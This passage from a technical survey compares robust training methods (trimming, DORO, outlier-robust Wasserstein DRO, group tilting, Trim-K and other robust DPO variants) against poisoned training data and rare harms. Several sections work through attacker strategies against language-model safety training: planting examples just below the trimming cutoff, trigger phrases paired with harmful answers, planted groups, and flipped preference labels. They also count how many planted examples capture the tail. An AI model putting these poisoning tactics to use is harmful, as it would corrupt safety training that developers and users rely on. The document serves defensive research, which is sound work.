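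The proof that trimming is necessary uses a single planted point. Suppose the trainer doesn't trim, and the trained parameters stay within some bounded region no matter what a small amount of contamination contains. The attacker picks parameters far outside the region and finds an input on which the resulting model's prediction differs enormously from that of every model inside the region. The attacker then makes a small share of the data copies of this input, labelled with the distant model's prediction. The distant model fits the planted data perfectly and has a finite loss on the clean data. Every model inside the region has a far larger loss on the planted data, so training must choose parameters outside the region, which contradicts the assumption.

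Ordinary training fails this test too, and ignoring the easy examples makes no difference. The proof depends on predictions that can differ without limit, as in linear or exponential regression, so it doesn't directly cover language models, whose predictions are probabilities.

You and Liu also consider an attacker who sees the clean sample before changing a share ε of it. For linear regression with an extra processing step after training, part of the error is proportional to √ε, and more data can't remove it. When ε is 0.2%, √ε is about 4.5%, so the error can be much larger than the contamination share suggests, even if the estimator doesn't break down.

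### DORO

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, apply trimming to neural networks. DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. In each step of training, the trainer:

1. draws a batch of examples and computes their losses;
2. sorts the losses and drops the highest share δ;
3. applies DRO, either CVaR or the chi-square version, to the remaining examples;
4. updates the model once and draws a new batch.

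DORO differs slightly from RVaR in that it averages the worst share α of the examples that remain after trimming. With 10,000 examples, it would drop 20 and average about the next 100, whereas RVaR would average the next 80. An example that DORO drops from one batch can still count in another.

Working in batches weakens the protection. The trainer has to drop a whole number of examples, so at δ = 0.2% DORO drops none from a batch of fewer than 500. If 20 of the 10,000 examples are planted, a batch of 500 contains one on average, but about 26% of batches contain two or more. Each planted example that isn't dropped takes one of about five places in the tail. If the planted examples have the highest losses, they keep about 7% of the weight on average, compared with 20% without trimming. About 37% of batches contain no planted example, and in those the trainer drops a genuine one.

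Zhai and colleagues first tested why DRO often performs badly in practice. They trained small networks on 5,049 criminal records from COMPAS. Both versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down between epochs even though the training loss fell steadily. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated both steps until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining examples, both versions of DRO became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels made DRO inaccurate and unstable again but affected ordinary training only slightly.

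The removal test is weak evidence that outliers caused the problem, because the hardest fifth of the data must also include many genuine but difficult cases. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers introduced those errors themselves.

They then compared DORO with DRO on COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and CivilComments, a set of 269,038 online comments that a language model has to classify as toxic or not. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

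| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO did better than DRO in every comparison, but only the CVaR result on CelebA and the small gains on COMPAS clearly exceed the statistical uncertainty. Training also became steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points for CVaR, and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO.

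The comparison somewhat favours DORO because the researchers chose α and δ to maximise worst-group accuracy, and DORO has one more setting to tune. They also used group labels in the validation data to choose which epoch's model to keep. They tried several ways to choose without these labels and found none satisfactory.

Some methods described as robust to outliers don't drop high losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that one version of DRO designed to handle outliers approaches CVaR in a limiting case and may still give outliers in the training data a lot of weight.

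### How much error trimming leaves

Zhai and colleagues also prove how close DORO can come to the best possible model. The result depends on how heavy the tail of the clean losses is. Suppose the average of L^(2k) is at most σ^(2k), where a larger k means a lighter tail. With the right trimmed share, the CVaR of the model that minimises the DORO objective exceeds the lowest achievable CVaR on clean data by at most a constant times

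σ × ε^(1 − 1/(2k))

Chi-square DRO has a worse exponent, 1/2 − 1/(2k). A matching lower bound shows that no method that uses only the contaminated data can improve on these rates in every case.

An example shows where the CVaR rate comes from. Suppose a share ε of the cases are failures with a loss of σ × ε^(−1/(2k)), the largest that the limit on the tail allows. They add σ × ε^(1 − 1/(2k)) to the average loss and about 1/α times as much to the CVaR. An attacker could plant examples that look exactly like these failures. The learner can't tell from the data whether the failures are real or planted, so in one of those two situations it will be wrong about the CVaR by about the amount they add to it.

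With ε at 0.2% and α at 1%, such failures can add about 4.5σ to the CVaR if k = 1, and about 0.9σ if k = 2. Mulumudi and colleagues find the same 1/α amplification in the error bound for a different robust estimator. So robust methods can stop planted examples from moving the result arbitrarily far, but the remaining error still grows as the tail fraction α shrinks.

Another theorem gives a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share α of the clean data. The average loss on the worst group is at most the larger of three times the CVaR that DORO measures and

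3σ√(ε / (1 − ε)) / α

For the safety set with k = 1, σ is about 1.41 and the second quantity is about 19, more than three times the clean CVaR of 5.61. The guarantee therefore rules out disaster but provides little evidence about whether the model is safe.

### An extension to survival models

DORO has to rank examples by their individual losses, which isn't possible for every model. A survival model predicts how long patients will live, and the widely used Cox version compares each patient who dies with all those still under observation at that time, so its loss is defined over groups of patients. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) solves this with two sets of weights. One set reduces the weight of apparent outliers, and the other concentrates on the hardest share α of what remains. The trainer adjusts the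 two sets in turn, using the gradient of the whole loss. When each example has its own loss, the method gives the same result as DORO with CVaR.

In a simulation, Kim and colleagues trained models on 3,000 patients, of whom 90% came from one group, 8% from another and 2% were outliers. They measured the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Random ranking would score 0.5. On the worst group, the standard Cox model scored about 0.55 and the new method about 0.70. Without trimming, the new method's results fluctuated widely during training.

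They also used two medical datasets, METABRIC (breast cancer) and FLC (a blood test in the general population). To create outliers, they reversed the predicted risks of the 2% of training patients at highest risk. The table gives results for linear models. The Brier score measures errors in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | Worst-group C-index, METABRIC | Worst-group C-index, FLC | Brier score, FLC |
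|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox model | 0.501 | 0.618 | 0.100 |
| Cox model robust to outliers | 0.562 | 0.611 | 0.096 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.574 | 0.626 | 0.107 |
| New method | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.119 |

The gain on METABRIC is substantial. On FLC it is much smaller than the variation between runs, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate. The researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest tail loss on validation data, which a developer could also do. The DORO experiments used group labels to choose theirs.

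### Choosing the trimmed share without knowing the contamination share

A developer rarely knows how much of the data is planted, and trimming too little or too much does harm. Suppose again that 20 of the 10,000 examples are planted and have a loss of 20. If the trainer trims 0.1%, half of the planted examples remain and the RVaR is 7.40. If the trainer trims 0.5%, all the planted examples go, but so do the 30 worst genuine ones, and the RVaR is 5.24. DORO's guarantees require the trimmed fraction δ to be at least the planted fraction ε, so a developer who is unsure of ε has a reason to trim generously, but trimming too much discards genuine catastrophes.

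Hu and colleagues propose using a clean validation set to choose the loss cutoff. The trainer first trains an ordinary model for a while, then measures its losses on the clean examples and discards every training example whose loss exceeds the mean clean loss by more than one standard deviation. They tested this on 50,000 handwritten digits after randomly changing some of the labels.

| Wrong labels | Examples above the cut | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ranked range |
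|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,722 | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| 15,000 | 16,431 | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 20,000 | 21,026 | 87.8% | 91.9% |

The estimates are fairly close, and accuracy improved. But each estimate is too high, so in the first test the trainer discarded at least 1,722 correctly labelled images. Discarding them was harmless because the set contains common digits. In the safety set, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the rule would discard every example with a loss above 2, including 13.5% of the clean examples and the entire 1% tail. The rule suits data with many errors and no important rare cases.

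Zhai and colleagues tried several values of δ, the fraction of highest-loss examples discarded, on CelebA and found that worst-group accuracy peaked at 0.5%. They suspect that about 0.5% of the labels are wrong. Their smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the images, so if its images had the highest losses, discarding 0.5% could remove more than half of the group.

Trimming apparently worked on CelebA, but the settings there were much gentler than a 1% tail. Worst-group accuracy was highest with the tail fraction α at 25%, where each example in the tail gets about four times its normal weight. Trimming 0.5% of the data then removes only 2% of the tail, while trimming 0.2% with a 1% tail removes a fifth of it. The CelebA result is therefore weak evidence that trimming would work with a very small tail fraction.

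### Poison just below the cut

An attacker who expects trimming has no reason to plant examples with the highest losses. Suppose the attacker plants 20 examples with losses of about 6.2, just below the cut in the safety set. The trainer discards the 20 worst genuine failures and averages the next 80 examples, including the 20 planted ones. The planted examples then carry 25% of the weight, compared with 20% under CVaR training. The measured RVaR rises only from 5.20 to 5.58, so a developer watching it for signs of tampering might see nothing unusual.

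The next table shows how many examples an attacker has to add to the 10,000 clean ones to take over the part of the tail that the trainer averages.

| Method and attack | Half of the weight | All of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, planted losses the highest | 51 | 102 |
| RVaR, planted losses the highest | 61 | 102 |
| RVaR, planted losses just below the cut | 41 | 81 |

Trimming makes the attack slightly harder for a careless attacker but easier for a well-informed one, because the trainer discards the genuine failures that would have competed with the planted examples.

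To hit the target with 20 planted examples, their losses have to lie between about 4.83 and 6.21, meaning the model gives the planted answer a probability between 0.2% and 0.8%. An attacker who can calculate the starting losses can reword examples until they fit. Keeping the losses in that range during training is harder, since the thresholds move as the model improves. If the model learns the genuine examples faster, a planted example may end up above the cut and lose all its weight.

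A developer could make the cutoff less predictable by varying δ at random or keeping it secret. This would stop an attacker from targeting the cutoff precisely, but a planted example with a loss in the middle of the range would still get through. In models with many parameters, planted examples can also do harm without having unusual losses.

None of the experiments with these methods tested an attacker of this kind. The outliers occurred naturally or came from random label errors or, in the survival data, from reversing predicted risks. The results show that trimming helps against outliers like these, which are a much easier problem than poisoning.

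### When the deployed mix differs from the training data

Trimming can also make a trained model fragile in a way that the breakdown point does not measure. Embrechts and colleagues call an optimised choice robust if its actual risk stays close to the calculated risk when the investor's model of the world is slightly wrong. In machine learning, the training data corresponds to the investor's model, and the cases the finished model is used on correspond to the true world.

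Minimising the VaR failed this test in all three investment problems. The positions with the lowest VaR can have large losses just beyond the threshold, where the VaR does not count them. The position with the lowest CVaR can have a similar shape, but the CVaR already includes the large losses, so a small change in their frequency affects it only slightly.

The result for the CVaR can fail if the true distribution may have an infinite mean. In one example, the VaR became robust when the investor prepared for the worst of several similar worlds, but the best position still carried a small probability of a large loss.

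Embrechts and colleagues did not study the RVaR, but it has a similar limitation because it ignores the worst share δ of cases. Suppose a trained model has a loss of 1,000 on 0.2% of cases and exponential losses on the rest. With δ at 0.2% and α at 1%, the RVaR is 5.8 and the CVaR is 205. If the share of bad cases then grows to 0.3%, the RVaR jumps to 130, while the CVaR rises to 304.

This is consistent with You and Liu's proof that robustness requires trimming. They asked how far contaminated training data can move the model's parameters, and trimming limits that movement. Embrechts and colleagues asked how much the actual risk of a finished choice can differ from its measured risk when the world differs from the data, and trimming can increase that difference.

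For a language model, the difference matters because users decide which cases are common. Someone looking for a jailbreak will try many prompts, keep the ones that work and share them. A failure that made up 0.1% of the training set, and that the trainer discarded as a probable outlier, could then make up a much larger share of the requests the model receives.

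## Limiting influence without discarding the highest losses

Trimming by loss assumes that planted examples have unusually high losses, so it can miss examples that each have an ordinary loss but together pull the model in one direction. Several methods instead limit how much examples can influence the model, or estimate the tail of the loss distribution without relying on its most extreme members. Some cope well with contaminated data, but most of those give up the extra weight on rare failures.

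### Outliers with ordinary losses

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* gives a counterexample to the trimming step in DORO. The task is to estimate the centre of a set of points in d dimensions. The clean points follow a standard normal distribution around zero, and the loss on each point is its squared distance from the estimate. The tail fraction is 100%, so this is ordinary training apart from the trimming.

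The attacker puts a share ε of the data at a single point, at distance √d from the centre along the first axis. In many dimensions almost every clean point is also about √d from the centre, so the planted points are no further out than the others. Training then goes as follows:

1. The estimate starts at the mean of all the data, which the planted points have pulled a distance of ε√d towards themselves.
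2. The planted points lie on the side to which the estimate has moved, so their losses are lower than those of typical clean points.
3. The trainer discards the share ε with the highest losses, which are all clean points, and disproportionately ones on the far side.
4. The mean of the remaining points is slightly closer to the planted ones, and the next round starts from there.

Suppose that d is 10,000, ε is 1%, and the estimate starts 1 unit from the true centre. The planted points have losses of about 9,801, while the clean losses average about 10,001 with a standard deviation of 141. Trimming therefore removes only clean points, those with losses above roughly 10,330, and the estimate settles about 1.01 units from the centre, slightly farther away than it started. It stays far from the planted points because they make up only about 1% of the remaining data. The error grows with √d, whereas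 better estimators keep it below a constant multiple of √ε (here √ε is 0.1) in any number of dimensions.

The counterexample concerns trimming, not tail emphasis. With a tail fraction of 1%, these planted points would get no weight because their losses are below average.

The paper also criticises DORO's theory, which assumes a limit on the losses instead of on the data. DORO's guarantee for estimating a centre allows an error proportional to ε^(1/4), whereas established robust estimators achieve ε^(3/4) under comparable conditions. At ε = 0.2%, these factors are 0.21 and 0.009.

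### Averaging the pull of each example robustly

The paper's own method treats contamination and later changes in the mix of cases as separate problems. The paper proposes two tests for any method meant to handle both. The method should reduce to standard robust learning from contaminated data when the mix doesn't change, and to standard DRO when the data are clean.

For changes in the mix, they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The mathematical opponent in this kind of DRO moves examples instead of reweighting them, by at most ρ on average, and can't change their labels. Suppose that the model scores an input x as w·x, and that the loss is convex and changes by at most ζ per unit of score. For standard losses of this kind, an earlier result gives the worst case exactly:

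worst-case loss = average loss + ρζ‖w‖

Moving an input by one unit changes its score by at most ‖w‖, the length of the parameter vector, and so changes the loss by at most ζ‖w‖. DRO then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters.

The remaining difficulty is to minimise the average loss on clean data without knowing which examples are clean. The method works in rounds:

1. Each example i has a number aᵢ that tracks the slope of its loss at the current score.
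2. The trainer multiplies each input by its slope. The average of the resulting vectors, aᵢxᵢ, plays the part of the gradient.
3. The trainer estimates that average with a robust procedure instead of simply adding up.
4. The trainer moves the parameters, updates every slope from the raw data, and starts again. The final model averages the parameters from all rounds.

The robust procedure in step 3 finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. It scores each vector by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, reduces the weight of the highest-scoring fraction ε, and repeats until it has removed about 2ε of the total weight. In the counterexample, the variance is about 100 along the first axis and 1 along every other. Their losses did not identify the planted points, but these points share a direction, so they score about 9,800, while a typical clean point scores about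 2. The planted points therefore lose all their weight in the first pass.

Under this method, the worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times

σζ‖w*‖√ε

where σ² is the largest variance of the clean inputs in any direction and w* is the best set of parameters. The guarantee holds against an attacker who sees the clean data and then replaces any share ε of it, and it assumes nothing about the labels.

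The guarantee requires at least about (d ln d)/ε examples, ignoring constants. With 10,000 examples and ε at 0.2%, that allows only about nine features. If planted inputs can't be longer than typical clean ones, a plain average is off by only about εσ√d, so the robust procedure improves on it only when d exceeds 1/ε, or 500. The guarantee would then require over 1.5 million examples. The theory therefore does not guarantee any improvement over ordinary training for 20 planted examples among 10,000.

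The method also doesn't emphasise the tail, because its objective is an average plus a penalty. It may even neglect rare harms, because twenty genuine requests of one unusual kind can look just like a planted cluster. Both are small groups of examples that push the model in the same direction. A developer could instead apply the robust procedure to the gradients of the 100 hardest examples. But the 20 planted examples would then make up 20% of the data, so √ε would be 0.45, and the proof doesn't cover cases where the planted data affects which examples are in the tail.

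### Small shifts and arbitrary outliers together

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, handle both kinds of change with one distance. They assume the data can change in two steps before reaching the trainer. First, every example may move, by at most ρ on average. Then an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the examples with arbitrary data.

To undo the second step, the trainer measures the Wasserstein distance after setting aside the share ε of the data whose removal reduces that distance most. The trainer then minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within ρ of the observed data under this distance. These distributions must also meet a condition assumed of clean data, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Otherwise, the opponent could put a share ε of the probability arbitrarily far away and make the worst average loss unlimited.

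A version of the problem that a computer can solve shows how this works. For movement measured by average distance, the trainer minimises over the model's parameters and over two prices, λ₁ and λ₂:

λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + CVaR of [max over z of ℓ(z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − x‖]

For each training example x, the opponent chooses a worse version z. The adjusted loss is the loss at z minus two penalties, which are λ₂ times the distance between x and z, and λ₁ times the squared distance between z and a rough estimate of the centre, z₀. The CVaR averages the highest 1 − ε share of adjusted losses and excludes the rest. A planted example very far from the centre has such large penalties that its adjusted loss is low, so the CVaR excludes it. The method therefore removes outliers for their distance from the centre rather than for their loss.

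The critique in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* applies when the trainer knows little about the variance of clean data. As the limit on variance grows, λ₁ goes to zero and the penalty disappears. If ρ is also zero, only the CVaR with a tail fraction of 1 − ε remains, and it keeps the planted examples while dropping easy genuine ones. The critique is correct, but at ε = 0.2% this CVaR gives no example more than 1.002 times its normal share of the weight. The method would then be about as vulnerable as ordinary training, and far less vulnerable than CVaR training with a 1% tail.

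Nietert and colleagues prove that the resulting model's average loss on clean data exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times the steepness of the best model's loss times one of two factors:

- ρ + √(dε), if the clean data have limited variance;
- ρ + ε√(d + ln(1/ε)), if they also have tails as light as a normal distribution's.

With 100 features and ε at 0.2%, the parts due to outliers are 0.45 and 0.02, so the assumption about the tails matters a great deal. In general, no method can do substantially better when the attacker chooses a class of losses of limited steepness and the trainer must do well on all of it. If the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the features, k can replace d in the bounds. In experiments on simple regression and classification tasks with contaminated data, the method did better than standard Wasserstein DRO.

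In safety training, the method's weakness is that a planted example doesn't have to be far from the centre. An attacker can add a trigger phrase to an ordinary request and attach a harmful answer. If the numerical representation of that text lies among those of genuine requests, the distance penalty won't remove the example. The method could instead ignore a rare and dangerous kind of request because it may lie further out.

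### Extrapolating the tail from moderate losses

A developer who only wants to measure the tail can calculate the CVaR from a fitted curve, but Cont and colleagues showed that the usual fits are sensitive to extreme values. In *A note on the statistical robustness of risk measures*, Zhelonkin and Chavez-Demoulin derive the influence functions of such estimates and find that, under various distributions, these functions are unbounded for maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method. They then use the functions to construct robust alternatives.

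The principle is simple. If a fitted curve has one parameter m, the influence of a loss z on the CVaR is

(rate at which the CVaR changes with m) × (influence of z on the estimate of m)

so a limit on the second factor also limits the product. In the safety set, the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean m, and the CVaR at 1% is 5.605m. Maximum likelihood estimates m by the average loss, which has no such limit. A simple robust alternative divides the median loss by ln 2, because the median of an exponential distribution is m ln 2. Adding one example, however extreme, then changes the CVaR by at most about 0.0008.

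The next table shows the three estimates in two scenarios. In the first, an attacker replaces 20 easy examples with ones that have a loss of 20. In the second, genuine catastrophes with a loss of 20 make up 0.5% of cases, and the remaining losses follow an exponential distribution.

| Estimate of the CVaR at 1% | Clean data | 20 planted examples | Genuine catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst 1% | 5.6 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
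| Exponential curve, fitted by the mean | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Exponential curve, fitted by the median | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If the exponential shape is right, the median fit is also more precise than direct averaging (a standard error of 0.08 compared with 0.14) because it uses all 10,000 examples instead of 100. But if the worst failures don't follow the pattern of the moderate ones, as in the last column, the true tail average is 13.1 and the robust curve misses them completely. Jailbreaks may well be like this, since a model can handle moderately difficult requests and still fail completely on one unusual format.

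The attacker can also add very easy examples instead of extreme ones. Adding 1,000 of them lowers the median fit from 5.6 to 4.8, but lowers the direct average only to 5.5. A robust fit limits the effect of any one example, but it can be more vulnerable than the direct average to many unremarkable ones.

Fitting a curve is also of little use as a training objective. If a trainer minimised the median fit, the updates would come from examples near the median, and the model would learn nothing directly from its worst failures. Zhelonkin and Chavez-Demoulin recommend looking at robust and non-robust estimates together when banks calculate the capital they need, and a safety team could do the same. If the direct average is 8.7 and the fitted value is 5.6, a few examples dominate the tail and someone should read them. The team can't tell from the gap alone whether those examples are planted or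 genuine.

### Tilting within and across groups

Li, Beirami and colleagues combine a negative tilt, which suppresses high losses, with a positive one, which emphasises them, by applying them at different levels. The trainer first computes a tilted loss for each group g with a negative tilt τ:

R_g = (1/τ) × ln(average of e^(τLᵢ) within the group)

and then combines the groups with a positive tilt t:

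(1/t) × ln(average of e^(tR_g), with each group counted by its size)

Suppose 100 genuine requests about one rare harm each have a loss of 3, and an attacker adds 5 examples with a loss of 20 to the same group. The group's ordinary average loss rises from 3 to 3.8. With τ = −1, the tilted loss rises only to 3.05, and each planted example gets less than a ten-millionth of the weight of a genuine one. With t = 1, the genuine examples still get about 13 times as much weight as examples in a group where every loss is 0.5.

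This works only if the attacker can't control a whole group. If 20 planted examples, each with a loss of 10, form their own group, there are no milder examples for the negative tilt to favor, so the group's tilted loss is 10. If the other 10,000 examples all have losses of 0.5, the planted group gets 96% of the total weight. A contributor who can choose an example's category, or invent a new one, may be able to create such a group. The developer can make this attack harder by assigning the categories and refusing to give extra weight to very small groups.

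Easy planted examples can also hide a dangerous group. If the attacker adds 5 examples with losses near zero to the same 100 genuine ones, the group's tilted loss falls from 3 to 2.35. The easy examples take half of the weight within the group, and the weight of each genuine example falls by about 70%. The group's ordinary average loss would fall only from 3 to 2.86.

The negative tilt can't distinguish a planted outlier from a severe genuine failure either, so a single catastrophic case in a group of mild ones loses its weight. Tilting at both levels therefore protects rare harms that have their own label, but not unexpected harms within a familiar category.

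### Preference data

DPO's loss on a pair of answers is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

where the margin m measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the starting model did. A flipped label replaces m with −m. The pull of one pair on the margin never exceeds 1, so under equal weights no single pair can dominate. The methods differ in what they do about many flipped pairs.

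#### Removing the pairs that matter most

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes two defences for the fixed-feature models that Yang and colleagues attacked. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by a constant βvᵢ, where vᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features. The trainer can therefore calculate the impact of each possible flip, β‖vᵢ‖, before training and without knowing which labels are wrong. An attacker who only flips labels can't change this value.

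Trim-K sets K to an upper limit on the number of flips, removes the K pairs with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those K pairs but gives the pair at rank r a weight of e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where τ is now a positive setting that controls how gently the weights are reduced. Neither method is designed to identify the flipped pairs.

The error has two parts: the bias from removing clean pairs, and the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. Let s_(j) be the j-th highest score. The researchers prove that together these parts change the average gradient by at most

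(K × s_(K+1) + sum of the K highest scores)/N + K × s_(K+1)/(N − K)

This formula alone doesn't prove that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, which is never more than the limit for Trim-K. For example, if the 20 highest scores among 10,000 pairs are 0.2 and the next is 0.1, the limit is 0.0004 without a defence and 0.0008 with trimming. The true bias from trimming may be much smaller than its limit, so experiments are needed to determine whether trimming helps.

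In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They compared the resulting model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers with those of a model that DPO had trained on clean data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. When the attacker flipped exactly the pairs with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 with DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K.

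Trimming helped much less against an attack that chose its flips to reach a particular target model. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the divergence was 0.130 without trimming, 0.123 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.118 with Trim-K. Trim-K therefore reduced the divergence by only 9% compared with the penalty alone, far less than the 88% that trimming removed when the attacker did exactly what it guards against. At smaller attack sizes, the harm from losing clean pairs could outweigh the benefit.

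Trim-K may also be a poor choice for safety data because it could remove the comparisons most useful for teaching the model about serious harms. Pairs score highest when their two answers differ most, and a firm refusal differs greatly from detailed harmful help.

#### Allowing for three kinds of shift

Jian and Yang assume that the deployed model may face a different mix of groups, different prompts and different preferences. Their opponent can change all three within separate limits. At the preference level, the opponent may flip each label with a probability of up to ρ. Flipping a label changes the loss by exactly m, so the worst case is

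ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ × max(m, 0)

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, whereas this loss is lowest at m = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 5%. At that setting, the model learns to treat a stated preference as at most about 95% certain. This limits a flipped pair's influence once the model agrees with it. While the model disagrees, m is negative and the extra term is zero, so the flipped pair influences the model as strongly as under DPO.

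At the prompt level, the opponent slightly changes the numerical representation of each prompt. At the group level, it moves weight towards the group with the highest loss, but no group's share can rise by more than a set limit. A group of 20 planted examples among 10,000 normally has 0.2% of the weight. Pure group DRO could raise that to 100%, while a limit of 10 percentage points caps it at 10.2%, which is still 51 times the normal share.

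Jian and Yang tested the method on a dataset of emotional text, which they clustered into six groups. The table gives the share of preferences that the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 predicted correctly when all three kinds of shift occurred together. Dr.DPO and WDPO are earlier robust variants of DPO.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 76.4% |
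| Dr.DPO | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| WDPO | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| Three-level method, group weighting only | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| Three-level method, preference penalty only | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| Three-level method, prompt changes only | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Three-level method, all parts | 85.3% | 79.9% |

Almost all of the gain for the worst group came from changing the prompts. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, giving extra weight to groups with high losses raised worst-group accuracy by itself only from 82.6% to 82.9%. If this pattern held for safety data, a developer could improve results for the worst group by changing the prompts, without giving planted examples much extra weight. But the models were small, the training labels were not poisoned, and the task was classifying emotions, which has little to do with serious harm.

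#### Earlier variants of DPO

The earlier variants make different assumptions about which labels are wrong. The oldest of them, rDPO, dates from 2024 and assumes that chance flips each label with a known probability ε. Its loss is

[(1 − ε) × ln(1 + e^(−m)) − ε × ln(1 + e^m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct label, so errors from random flips cancel out in large datasets, but errors from flips chosen by an attacker don't. The loss also raises the largest pull a single pair can have from 1 under DPO to (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.1 for ε = 10% and 3 for ε = 40%.

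Dr.DPO, from 2025, in effect applies a negative tilt, which gives less weight to pairs with high losses. The weights depend on the model's current judgement, so a genuine preference that the model gets badly wrong loses weight just as a flipped one does. In Jian and Yang's tests without poison, Dr.DPO's worst-group accuracy on the Llama model was 2.5 to 5.2 points below DPO's in all five settings. On Qwen it was higher than DPO's in two settings and lower in three.

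WDPO and KLDPO, also from 2025, are designed to handle shifts in the preference data as a whole. KLDPO limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the reweighted data, which leads to a positive exponential tilt. This tilt gives high-loss pairs more weight, so KLDPO has the same weakness as other tail-emphasising methods.

Jian and Yang compared their three-level method with rDPO and Dr.DPO after flipping 10% to 40% of the training preferences. When they flipped random pairs, rDPO did best, as expected from its assumptions, and the three-level method generally beat DPO. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward-model margins, Dr.DPO did well at low poisoning rates and the three-level method did best at higher rates. Limiting confidence therefore seems to help most against an attacker who reverses the clearest preferences.

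None of these tests shows that a method can both resist poisoning and stay sensitive to rare harms. The three-level method comes closest, because it can favour the worst group within a limit, but Jian and Yang switched that part off in the poisoning test.

### The methods compared

In the table, d is the number of features and ε the contamination share.

| Method | Main assumption | Influence of a planted example | Contamination tolerated | Sensitivity to rare harms | Main cost |
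|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust averaging of gradients | Linear model, convex loss of limited slope, clean inputs of limited variance | Bounded | Any small share ε, with an error that grows as √ε | No extra weight; may remove a rare group | About (d ln d)/ε examples |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Clean data of limited variance | Small if the example is far from the centre, near normal if it looks typical | Up to 49%, with an error that grows as √(dε) | Prepares for small shifts; may ignore unusual requests | Looser guarantees as d grows |
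| Tail curve fitted by the median | The curve has the right shape | Bounded | Just under half the data | Only if extremes follow the pattern of moderate losses | Measures the tail but is a poor training objective |
| Tilting within and across groups | The attacker controls no whole group | Almost none for a high loss in a genuine group; unbounded through a planted group | A minority of high losses in each group | High for labelled groups, low for severe cases within them | Reliable group labels |
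| Trim-K DPO | Fixed features and at most K flips | None for removed pairs; limited by the next highest score for the rest | K flips | Low if safety comparisons have high scores | Loss of clean pairs |
| Three-level DPO | Separate limits on three kinds of shift | As under DPO while the model disagrees with the pair; group weighting adds a limited amount | Tests with 10% to 40% of labels flipped, without group weighting | Some, if group weighting is on | Group labels and extra computation |
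| rDPO | Random flips at a known rate | Slightly to moderately higher than under DPO | Random flips below 50% | No extra weight | An estimate of the flip rate |
| Dr.DPO | Wrong labels have high losses | Shrinks as the loss rises | Did well at low rates of margin-based flips | Low | Often lower worst-group accuracy |

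## Checking, capping and certifying heavily weighted examples

A planted example can have the same loss and gradient length as a genuine failure, so no rule based on those numbers alone can always tell the planted example from the genuine one. But a developer can also read the example, and often knows who supplied it. These checks take less work under tail emphasis, because the attacker's extra influence comes from a small number of heavily weighted examples.

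### Reading the tail

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, describe exhaustive quality checks as impractical for modern datasets. Checking only the examples that get extra weight is more manageable. In the set of 10,000 safety examples with a 1% tail, reading the 100 tail examples takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. With a million examples, the tail holds 10,000 and takes about 330 hours to read.

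A reviewer can spot problems that the loss doesn't show, such as a malware request answered with working code instead of a refusal, but reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an attacker planted 20 of the 100 tail examples, and the reviewer misses 10% of planted examples and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine ones. The first pass removes 18 planted examples and 4 genuine ones. The 22 next-hardest examples then move into the tail and must also be checked, so the reviewer reads about 123 in all. Two planted examples remain, and the attacker's share of the weight falls from 20% to 2%.

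If a reviewer misses a fraction m of planted examples, the attacker needs 1/m times as many to get the same share. If the reviewer misses 10%, the attacker must plant 200 examples to regain the full 20% share, and 180 rejections would alert any developer. But an attacker may write examples to fool reviewers, and if half get through, 40 are enough.

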